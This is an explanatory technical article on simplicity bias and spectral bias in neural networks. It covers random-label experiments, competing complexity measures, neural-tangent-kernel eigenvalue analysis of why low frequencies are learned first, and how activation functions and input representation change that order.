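# Simplicity bias and spectral bias in neural networks, and where they mislead

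## What do "simplicity bias" and "spectral bias" claim?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to end up with, or learn first, simple functions among the many that fit their training data. Spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, is a form of simplicity bias in which a network learns the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. Researchers have used both ideas to explain why very large networks predict well on examples outside their training data. Since about 2020, they have also used them to explain why the same networks fail after small changes in the data.

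A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It passes its input through layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a fixed nonlinear function to them. This function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, u), which turns negative numbers into zero. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

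A network generalizes when it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. The difference between the two error rates is called the generalization gap. This assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Under distribution shift the source changes, as when a model trained on one hospital's X-rays is used on X-rays from another. A small gap on the old source then doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the new one.

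### The random-label puzzle

Statistical learning theory, the classical account of generalization, considers the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. If that class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough examples the training error will probably be close to the error on new data, whatever the source of the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, present this as a preference for simplicity backed by a theorem. Simplicity here is a property of the class, not of any single function in it.

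Neural networks do not meet the condition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, where guessing gives 10%. The optimizer settings were the same in both cases, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fit 95.20% of the random labels.

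Explicit regularization, meaning techniques added to training to reduce overfitting, accounts for little of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues penalized large weights and added randomly cropped copies of the images, test accuracy on the true labels rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain was useful, but the network already generalized without either technique.

The same architecture and training procedure can therefore produce functions that generalize and functions that don't, all with zero training error. This is possible even when the labels are correct. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who used an "attack" data set to raise a standard network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%. Something must therefore determine which of the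 fitting functions a network learns. In linear models with more weights than examples, SGD is known to find the fitting solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Simplicity bias is the proposal that deep networks have a comparable preference among the functions that fit.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that neural networks favour simple functions can mean any of four things. The first is that a network fits simple functions early in training and complicated ones later. The second is that the function at the end of training is simpler than most others that would have fit the data equally well. The third is that a network with random weights probably computes a simple function even before training. The fourth and strongest is that a network with several useful features available relies only on the simplest one. A feature here is a property of the input, such as colour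 or shape, that helps to predict the label.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, a network can learn simple functions before complicated ones and still end up with a complicated one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with noise. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fit the training set, then fell while they fit the noise, and the complexity of the learned function rose steeply. Two networks that both learn simpler functions first can also end up with functions of different complexity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 randomly labelled bit strings to train Transformers, the architecture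 behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. Both moved from simpler to more complicated functions and reached zero training error, but the Transformers ended up with much simpler functions.

A method can also reach a simple function without learning anything in a particular order. For example, a computer could draw random weights repeatedly and stop at the first draw that fits the data. This search has no early or late stages, but it will end at a simple function if random weights favour simple functions.

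In a 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a tiny network with seven binary inputs, which can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions of those inputs. They estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude, and found that the probable ones had short descriptions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes similar later work. To extend the result from random weights to trained ones, the 2018 paper assumes that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error close to uniformly, which needs separate evidence.

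Simplicity bias can also mean that a network relies only on the simplest feature. A straight boundary between two classes can use colour alone or colour and size together, so the simplicity of the final function does not reveal which features it uses. Finding out requires shuffling a feature's values across the examples and checking whether the predictions change. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) ran this test on purpose-built data and found networks whose predictions stayed the same when every feature but the simplest was shuffled, a result it calls extreme simplicity bias. An experiment on the order of learning could not have shown this, because a network might learn the simplest feature first and add the others later.

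### What counts as simple

All four claims are indefinite until someone fixes a measure of simplicity. The literature uses at least six.

In spectral bias, simplicity means low Fourier frequency. Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves, and the wave sin(2πkz) completes k cycles as z goes from 0 to 1, so a wave with k = 5 is simpler than one with k = 50. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, train networks on sums of such waves and track which waves the networks have matched. Frequency here means how fast the output oscillates as the input changes, not how fine the detail in an image is. For example, a network that computes a weighted sum of pixels, with the weights forming a pattern of thin stripes, responds to very fine detail, but its output changes linearly with the pixels and does not oscillate.

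Shah and colleagues instead define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that predicts the label as well as that feature allows. If positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and negative ones to the left, one cut separates them, but if the negatives lie in the middle with positives on both sides, it takes two. The count is exact, but it requires data whose features the researcher already knows. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds this limitation in several of the older methods.

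Total variation can be computed on ordinary data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) draw a straight path between two training inputs, evaluate the network at points along it, and add up the absolute changes in the output, |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| and so on. They average this sum over many paths. An output that climbs once from 0 to 1 has total variation 1, and one that climbs to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again has total variation 3. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead fit a polynomial to the outputs along such a path and measure simplicity by its degree, weighted by the size of the coefficients. They propose this measure because they think the field lacks a broadly applicable one.

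The sensitivity of a function of bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all inputs. A constant function has sensitivity 0, and a function that copies one bit has sensitivity 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. The majority vote of three bits has sensitivity 1.5. Some papers divide by the number of bits n, so the maximum is 1.

Compressibility is the measure of simplicity with the longest theoretical history. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers substitute a compression method, usually Lempel-Ziv, which scans a sequence, builds a dictionary of the chunks in it, and takes the size of the dictionary as the complexity. To measure a function of seven bits, they write out its outputs for all 128 inputs in order and compress the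 result. A function that copies the last bit gives 010101…, which compresses to almost nothing, while 128 coin flips hardly compress at all. For networks with continuous inputs, *Neural Redshift* (2024) compresses the sequence of outputs along paths through the input space.

The sixth measure is the number of examples a learner needs, which depends on the learner's starting assumptions as much as on the task. Suppose the learner knows that the label of a 1,000-bit string always copies one particular bit, and must find out which. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so twenty examples are almost certainly enough. If the label could be any function of the 1,000 bits, no feasible number is enough, because the label of each unseen string could still be 0 or 1.

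### Where the measures disagree

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A very short program can compute it by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after division by two. But flipping any bit changes the answer, so the parity of n bits has sensitivity n, the maximum possible. The figures for 20 bits show how much program length and sensitivity differ as measures of parity's complexity.

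| Function of 20 bits | Shortest description | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | one line | 1 |
| Parity of all 20 bits | one line | 20 |
| A table of random outputs | about a million bits | about 10 |

Parity is about as simple as copying a bit when measured by description length, but more complex than a random function when measured by sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse can fail. Transformers have repeatedly done badly at learning parity, which counts against a preference for short programs and is what a preference for low sensitivity would predict.

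Other pairs of complexity measures can also disagree. The ramp 10x rises by 10 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its total variation is 10. The ripple 0.1·sin(20πx) completes ten cycles over the same interval, but its total variation is 4. The ramp is therefore more complex by total variation but simpler by frequency. Similarly, the string 010101… is highly compressible, but it has as many ones as zeros and therefore maximum entropy, as *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out. In practice, the measures tend to agree on neural networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several of them correlate, though they differ in which regularities they capture, and left open which one best captures the regularity of real data. Teney and colleagues report a close match between total variation and a Fourier-based measure.

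How simple a function is also depends on how the input is encoded. For example, we can replace each bit of an n-bit string with the parity of all the bits up to and including it. The last new bit is then the parity of the whole string, so the parity function becomes "copy the last bit" and its sensitivity falls from n to 1. "Copy the second bit" becomes a comparison of the first two new bits, and its sensitivity rises from 1 to 2. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which individual functions are simple holds under every encoding. Counting parameters is not a reliable measure of simplicity either, since the family sin(αx) has one adjustable number but can match any labels on arbitrarily many suitably chosen points.

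Their sharper complaint is that the newer accounts have no theorem comparable to the classical one, which connects the simplicity of a class to generalization. Researchers find that training favours functions with small weights, or smooth ones, or compressible ones, and call the property simplicity, which suggests that such functions ought to predict well. Valle Pérez and colleagues partly answer this by using the probabilities that random weights assign to functions to compute error bounds, which follow the true error on realistic image data. However, bounds of this type are tight only when the functions that fit the data are probable to begin with. That assumption about the data seems fair for photographs with true labels but is plainly false for random labels. A preference for simple functions can thus explain good predictions only when combined with a target that is simple by the same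 measure.

### How the terms arose

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues responded to the random-label result. They accepted that networks can memorize noise and asked whether networks also memorize when trained on real data. To track the complexity of the learned function during training, they measured the share of data points that have a differently classified point within a small distance, reasoning that a complicated function has boundaries close to many points. That share rose during training and was much higher for noise than for real images. This led to the paper's much-cited conclusion that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize.

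Two groups then independently found the frequency version. In July 2018, Xu, Zhang and Xiao reported in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* that networks learn the dominant low-frequency parts of a target quickly and the high-frequency parts slowly, which they named the Frequency Principle. Rahaman and colleagues, whose paper also first circulated in 2018, called it spectral bias. A follow-up, *Frequency Principle* (2019), credits both groups and extends the tests to standard image sets and a larger network. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (2025) reports exceptions in which some high-frequency parts can converge first while the training error is still sizeable.

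Most earlier authors had treated simplicity bias as beneficial. Shah and colleagues objected in 2020 that earlier work had looked only at settings in which every predictive feature was simple, so a preference for simple features could do no harm. In the same year, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis described the harm for a general audience in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. Their example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement correctly, but gets them wrong when the shapes swap corners, because it has learned position instead of shape. Classifying by position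 and classifying by shape both fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in those data favours the rule a person would choose. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between such rules as a trade-off between the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes.

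## Do networks learn low frequencies first, and why?

In most experiments, networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts. Researchers can observe this directly when the input is a single number, but for images they rely on indirect tests. The main explanation comes from the mathematics of very wide networks, for which researchers can calculate before training how quickly each part of the error will shrink. The same mathematics allows for networks and data sets in which low frequencies aren't learned first.

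### Sums of waves

Rahaman and colleagues built a target function on the interval from 0 to 1 by adding ten sine waves with random phases, whose frequencies ran from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced samples of this function. Each of the 80,000 training steps used all 200 points, so random batches could not influence the result. Every 100 steps, they used a Fourier transform to compare the size of each wave in the network's output with its size in the target. Across ten runs, the network matched the slowest waves first, then progressively faster ones.

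The order held even when the higher-frequency waves were larger. In another version of the experiment, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the 5-cycle wave to 1 for the 50-cycle wave. Squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so the 5-cycle wave contributed a hundredth as much to the initial error as the 50-cycle wave. The network still fit the 5-cycle wave first, so gradient descent doesn't simply remove the largest part of the error first.

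Rahaman and colleagues then moved the weights of trained networks a set distance in a random direction, repeated this for 100 directions, and measured how much of each wave remained. Fast waves lost amplitude at smaller distances than slow ones. The researchers take this to mean that a network produces a fast wave only when its weights are finely tuned to one another, so the weight settings that produce fast waves fill only a small volume of the space of possible weights.

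### Images

This kind of measurement isn't possible for images. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and the number of points needed for an ordinary Fourier transform grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rahaman and colleagues instead added a wave to the labels to see when a network learned it. They labelled two classes of digits 0 and 1 and added β·sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as a list of 784 numbers, k sets the wave's frequency and β its strength. They then tracked the error on held-out images whose labels didn't include the wave.

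Low-frequency noise worsened the network's best result on held-out images, and stronger noise worsened it more. Even strong high-frequency noise hardly changed that result. The held-out error fell early in training, while the network was learning the digits, and rose later, when it began to fit the noise. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall in accuracy with random labels.

A further experiment replaced the single wave with a mixture of eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel. These are patterns over the MNIST images that can be ranked from smooth to jagged, so they stand in for frequency. The jagged patterns had the most weight in the noise. The network fit the true labels by about the 200th iteration, when its error against them was lowest, and fit the jagged patterns afterward.

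*Frequency Principle* reports the same low-to-high order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in VGG16, a 16-layer image network. It also points out that most conventional iterative methods in scientific computing converge in the opposite order. The Jacobi method, for example, solves a system of equations by repeatedly recomputing each unknown from the current values of the others, and it removes high-frequency errors faster than low-frequency ones. So improving a solution in small steps does not always produce the order seen in neural networks. The first version of *Frequency Principle* stated the principle only for networks with small initial weights.

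Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, adapted the planted-wave test to modern image networks and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used a wave over the images to set how much of each label's probability moved from the correct class to an even spread over all classes. They counted a wave as learned if the network's predictions on new images matched the altered labels better than the original ones. Networks learned waves of low enough frequency almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency more readily than narrower ones.

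Their other test needs no change to the labels, so it also works on networks that someone else has trained. They blended one held-out image gradually into another, recorded the network's output probabilities at 50 to 100 points along the way, and computed how much of the variation lay at high frequencies. When they tested this measure on functions of known frequency, it ranked them correctly.

During training, the frequency rose along paths between two images of different classes and fell along paths between two images of the same class. More accurate networks had both higher frequencies between classes and lower frequencies within them, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, longer training, more data, better data augmentation, or training a second copy of the network on the first one's outputs. The paper describes this as higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near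 the examples of each class.

These results are evidence against the idea that the smoothest function generalizes best. A good classifier gives nearly constant answers inside a class and changes them abruptly at the boundary, and an abrupt change contains high frequencies. However, output probabilities level off near 0 and 1 as a network's confidence rises, so part of the measured fall in frequency within classes may come from rising confidence rather than a smoother internal function.

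The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. Frequencies between classes rose during training in the networks tested. Frequencies within classes fell in some designs, such as ResNets, and rose more slowly than those between classes in others, such as CoAtNets. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suspect that the cause is the variety within ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 had its highest within-class frequencies on the classes with the most varied images.

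### Function frequency and image frequency

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also varied the frequency of an image, meaning the fineness of its detail, while holding the frequency of the function fixed. They chose a pattern of stripes, broad in some runs and narrow in others, and measured how strongly each image contained it. They then added to the labels a wave that oscillated with that strength. The networks learned the wave most readily when the stripes were broad, but not when the pattern was a uniform grey.

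So at a fixed function frequency, learning still depends on which direction in image space the function follows. The researchers give several possible reasons without choosing among them. Natural images contain much more coarse than fine variation, so the training examples may cover the coarse directions better. The effect could also come from the small size of the fine components, or from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image.

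### The kernel explanation

The most precise explanation of spectral bias starts from how a training step on one example affects the network's outputs on others. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be its error on training example i, whose label is y_i. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If the training steps are small, gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights w at the rate

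dw/dt = −η Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j).

Here ∇f(x_j) is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how much the output on example j changes when that weight changes. The labels stay the same during training, so the error on example i changes exactly as fast as the output on example i, at the rate ∇f(x_i)·dw/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

dr_i/dt = −η Σ_j K_ij r_j, where K_ij = ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_j).

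In matrix form, this is dr/dt = −ηKr. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry K_ij measures how much a training step on example j changes the output on example i.

An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that K rescales without otherwise changing it: Kv_i = λ_i v_i. The number λ_i is its eigenvalue. Because K is symmetric, any set of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, each with some coefficient c_i. If K stays constant, every coefficient follows its own equation, dc_i/dt = −ηλ_i c_i, whose solution is

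c_i(t) = c_i(0)·exp(−ηλ_i t).

Errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore disappear quickly, and errors along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues disappear slowly.

Two training examples show why the quickly learned patterns are smooth. Suppose the examples are so similar that a step on one moves the other's output 90% as much as its own, so K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If the network's output is too high by the same amount on both, each correction also helps the other example, and the eigenvalue is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If the output is too high on one and equally too low on the other, each correction undoes most of the other, and the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The error the examples share therefore shrinks at 19 times the rate of the error that has opposite signs on the two.

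With many examples, errors that vary slowly have the same sign on neighbouring inputs, so the corrections add up, while errors that vary quickly change sign between neighbours, so the corrections cancel. When the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and K depends only on the angle between two inputs, the eigenvectors are exactly sine and cosine waves, with one eigenvalue for each frequency.

Suppose the eigenvalue for frequency k is λ₁/k², and the learning rate η is set so that ηλ₁ = 0.01. The error at frequency 1 then falls to about 5% of its starting value after 300 steps, because exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. At frequency 10 the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, so the same reduction takes 30,000 steps.

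| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Error left after 300 steps | Steps until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ₁ | 5% | 300 |
| 2 | λ₁/4 | 47% | 1,200 |
| 5 | λ₁/25 | 89% | 7,500 |
| 10 | λ₁/100 | 97% | 30,000 |

The percentages are relative to each wave's starting error, so they don't depend on its amplitude. This agrees with Rahaman and colleagues' finding that networks learn a small slow wave before a large fast one. But they used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the equations above don't describe their experiment exactly.

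A higher learning rate does not remove the gap. If ηλ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue, each step overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and training diverges. At the highest stable learning rate, the number of steps needed to learn the component along an eigenvector is therefore roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

A network trained for a limited time therefore learns mainly the lower frequencies. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² with frequency k, training four times as long doubles the highest frequency the network has learned. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) applies the same reasoning to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It finds that very wide models have learned the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above a cutoff set by the training time. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient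 Descent* (2026) notes that the delay for high frequencies hinders scientific computing, because solutions there often have fine detail.

### How quickly the eigenvalues fall

The 1/k² in the example matches a real case. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for very wide networks whose inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in any number of dimensions (*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, 2019). On a circle, the time needed to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency.

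They tested this by placing training inputs on a circle inside a 30-dimensional space and timing how long networks took to fit single waves of frequency k to within 5%. For a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units, the time grew as k^1.94. The exponent was also 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and it was 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, in which each layer's output is added to its input. These exponents agree well with the theory, even though the networks are much narrower than it assumes, but the test covered only inputs on a circle.

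Removing a network's bias terms can change the order in which it learns frequencies. A bias term is a constant that a unit usually adds to its weighted sum, and it is unrelated to spectral bias. When Basri and colleagues trained a network without bias terms, its learning time for even frequencies k grew as about k^2.15, but 1,800 iterations on odd frequencies had no significant effect on the error. That network could learn a wave of frequency 6 much more easily than one of frequency 5. The order of learning thus follows the eigenvalues, which usually but not always fall as frequency rises.

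In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a bound on the error of ReLU networks with one hidden layer along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the network is wide enough and has enough training examples, then after T steps this error is at most 2(1 − λ)^T times its initial size, plus a small remainder, where λ is the smallest of those eigenvalues. Low frequencies need less width and fewer examples, so a network too narrow to fit its whole training set can still learn the low-frequency parts of the target.

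The rates depend heavily on the number of inputs. On the sphere in d + 1 dimensions, the analogues of sine waves are spherical harmonics, which have an order k instead of a frequency. Cao and colleagues show that the eigenvalue for order k is at least a constant times the larger of k^(−d−1) and d^(−k+1). For a circle, d is 1 and k^(−d−1) is 1/k². If eigenvalues are about as small as this bound allows and k is large compared with d, doubling k multiplies the learning time by 4 on a circle, by 8 on an ordinary sphere, and by about 1,000 with ten inputs.

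With many inputs and a low order, d^(−k+1) applies instead, and each further order takes d times as long to learn. For inputs the size of an MNIST image, order 3 would take about 600,000 times as long as order 1. Networks learn real images much faster than this suggests, partly because real images lie close to a much smaller set instead of spreading uniformly over a sphere. According to Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, a 2020 follow-up by Basri and colleagues found that networks learn faster where training examples are denser, so the learned function reaches higher frequencies there.

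The rates also depend on which weights are trained. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) treats a ReLU network with one input in which training adjusts only the output weights. It shows that applying the kernel to a function and then differentiating four times gives back the original function. Four derivatives multiply a wave of frequency k by k⁴, so the eigenvalues must fall as 1/k⁴. After n training steps, the network has learned frequencies up to about n^(1/4), and frequency 10 takes 10,000 times as long as frequency 1. Training the hidden units as well adds a term to the kernel that comes from the slope of the ReLU. That slope is a step function, which is less smooth than the ReLU itself, so the eigenvalues fall only as 1/k².

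### The Fourier spectrum of a ReLU network

Rahaman and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which doesn't require very wide networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and computes a linear function in each. With one input, the output is a line with kinks, and each kink contributes waves whose amplitude falls as 1/k², where k is the frequency. For d inputs, Rahaman and colleagues derived that the amplitude falls as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the sides of the regions.

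The number of linear regions multiplied by the steepest slope in any of them also limits the amount of high-frequency content. The steepest slope can be no larger than the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Gradient descent increases the weights gradually from their small initial values, so on this account, the network cannot produce strong fast waves until late in training. In the wave experiment, the measured layer norms rose as the network fit higher frequencies.

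They also argued that the effect of a small weight change on the network's Fourier spectrum shrinks with frequency, at least as fast as 1/k. Each training step therefore changes the high-frequency parts of the output less than the low-frequency parts.

This explanation covers networks of any width and depth, but its predictions are weaker than the kernel's. An upper limit on the size of a wave doesn't tell us when the network reaches that size. The weights could also grow because the network is fitting high frequencies, since steeper functions need larger weights, rather than their growth determining when those frequencies are fitted. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this kind of analysis beyond ReLU networks. It shows that the smoother the network's function is, the less high frequencies contribute to changes in the loss, with separate results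 for the beginning, middle and end of training.

Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, identify a gap in such arguments. A training step might barely change a fast wave either because the model learns the wave slowly or because it cannot represent the wave at all. For models that add up fixed functions with adjustable coefficients, they show that the error at a frequency shrinks directly at a rate equal to the share of the wave that the model can represent times the average speed at which it learns that share. The error at one frequency can also affect the error at another, because waves are generally not eigenvectors of the training process. Wang and Gu give conditions under which the lower of two frequencies is learned first, but they state that lower frequencies do not always converge faster. Their theorems do not cover networks whose hidden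 units change during training.

### Changing the activation function

Both explanations trace spectral bias to the shape of each unit's activation function, so changing that function should change the bias. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* using the hat function, a triangular bump that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is 0 everywhere else.

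They first analysed networks with one input and fixed hidden units. In a ReLU network with n units, the largest eigenvalue is about n⁴ times the smallest, which is a factor of 100 million for 100 units. In a network of hat functions narrow enough to overlap only with their neighbours, this ratio stays bounded however many units there are. The ratio is large for ReLU units because two units whose kinks are close together produce almost the same ramp over most of the interval, whereas narrow hats overlap little. Training changes the output weights of two such ReLU units together, which changes the network's output smoothly, and it is slow to fit anything that depends on the small difference between them.

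In the experiments, networks with 8,000 hidden units learned the function sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. Networks with ReLU or tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) fit the waves in order of frequency, lowest first, but networks with hat units did not. The same difference between ReLU and hat networks appeared in a test with two inputs. The researchers report that hat networks also trained much faster.

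But the hat networks differed from the others in scale as well as in the shape of the function. In the one-input experiment, the hat network began with random weights eight times as large as those in the other networks. In the two-input experiment, the researchers multiplied the input of the hat function by 100, which makes the bumps narrower. The results therefore show that narrow hats remove the bias, but not how much of the effect comes from their shape rather than their scale. Scale alone can matter, since Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network of S-shaped units had no spectral bias under a suitable initialization.

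Hong and colleagues found that networks with sine units still learned low frequencies first, so an oscillating activation function isn't enough to remove the bias either. The next section covers how activation functions affect a network before training.

Hong and colleagues also conclude that the spectral bias of ReLU networks increases with width, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues find that wider networks learn a given wave more readily. These claims are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because extra units allow a network to represent higher-frequency waves, which are the slowest to learn. This widens the gap between the fastest- and slowest-learned parts without making any particular frequency harder to learn.

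### When the kernel does not stay constant

The exponential solutions above require K to remain constant during training. K depends on the weights, and it stays nearly constant only if the weights barely move. This happens in the lazy regime, where networks are very wide and their initial weights are suitably scaled. In networks of ordinary width, the hidden units change to respond to patterns that help with the task, and K changes with them. The eigenvalues at the start of training then no longer determine the order of learning.

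*Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) criticizes kernel analyses because they establish that the bias exists and how severe it is, but offer little guidance on how to modify a finite-width network to reduce it. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) uses the kernel account to argue that the bias should be strongest with smooth activation functions, small learning rates and optimizers based on plain SGD. Small learning rates also bring training closer to the continuous equation dr/dt = −ηKr.

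The exact solution assumes squared loss, under which each example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to its error r. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with labels, so the contribution is no longer proportional to the difference between output and label. The kernel still determines how examples affect one another, but each part of the error no longer shrinks along a separate exponential. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues still found spectral bias with cross-entropy, so the low-to-high order does not depend on the exact solution.

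### Data on a curve

In the first experiment, the network received a single number, and the waves were functions of that number. Rahaman and colleagues also ran a version in which they bent the interval from 0 to 1 into a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with L petals. A point z on the interval became the point at angle 2πz and distance 1 + ½·sin(2πLz) from the centre. The network received the two coordinates of this point and had to produce a sum of waves in z, with frequencies from 20 to 200.

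Spectral bias weakened and error fell as the flower gained petals. Similarly, when networks were trained to classify whether a single wave was above or below a threshold, their accuracy on a given wave rose with the number of petals. These tests covered frequencies up to 400 and flowers with up to 20 petals.

On a curve shaped like a 20-petal flower, the wave sin(2π·20z) oscillates 20 times along the curve, but it equals 2r − 2, where r is the distance from the centre. In the plane, r is a cone-shaped function with no oscillations. The network can therefore fit a fast wave along the curve by learning a slow function of its inputs. On a circle, which has no petals, the network has to produce the oscillations itself.

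Spectral bias thus concerns frequency with respect to the network's inputs, and a network can learn the same target quickly or slowly depending on how those inputs represent it. Changing the representation is one way to help networks learn high-frequency targets, as a later section explains.

In the flower experiment, two networks that differed only in their random initial weights both classified a wave of frequency 200 almost perfectly on a 20-petal flower, yet they disagreed widely at points off the curve. The data constrained the networks little at those points, and low frequency alone did not determine which function each network learned.

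### Principal modes of the data

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, argue that networks first learn functions that follow the main patterns of variation in the data set, whatever their frequency, and that the preference for low frequencies is a special case of this.

The argument applies to networks taken to infinite width and then infinite depth, with smooth, bounded activation functions such as sine and tanh. As inputs pass through the layers of such a network, their representations usually become either the same for all inputs or unrelated even for similar ones. Only one scale for the random initial weights avoids this. At that scale, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the matrix of similarities between the network's outputs for each pair of examples. If the inputs are not too large, this matrix is close to the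 matrix of similarities between the inputs themselves. The eigenvectors of the input similarity matrix are the principal modes of the data set, the patterns across examples that account for most of the similarity between them. The kernel's eigenvalues set the speed of learning, so such a network should learn along the strongest modes first.

Combette and colleagues illustrate this with an input z that first passes through a layer of random sine waves, whose frequencies cluster around μ with a spread σ. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency ω in z is proportional to exp(−(ω−μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω+μ)²/2σ²). When μ is 0, the eigenvalues are largest at low frequencies, which gives the usual bias. When μ is 10 and σ is 2, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is more than 100,000 times the eigenvalue at frequency 0, so the network should learn waves of frequency 10 long before it learns the target's average.

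The mathematical part of the claim is sound within these limits, and the paper's numerical tests support the formula for the kernel. In sine networks 256 units wide and 128 layers deep, initialized with orthogonal weight matrices (which preserve lengths and angles), the eigenvectors of the kernel and of the similarity matrix agreed almost perfectly. With ordinary random weights, they agreed much less closely. However, the tests do not track which parts of a target a network fits first during training. The theory also excludes ReLU, which is neither bounded nor smooth, and networks whose kernel changes as they learn.

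The example with random sine waves is also less of an exception than it seems. The network receives the outputs of the sine layer instead of z, and these already oscillate about as fast as the target. A wave of frequency 10 in z is then close to a weighted sum of the network's inputs, which does not oscillate as those inputs change. As with the flower, the network can learn a function that changes quickly with the original number because that function changes slowly with the inputs the network receives.

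Principal modes in general also vary slowly with the network's input. Every eigenvector of the input similarity matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue is a weighted sum of the input features, once each example has been scaled to the same length, and such sums are among the slowest-varying functions possible. Combette and colleagues' result therefore adds a ranking within the preference for low frequencies. Among functions that vary equally slowly, a network first learns those that follow the strongest patterns in the data.

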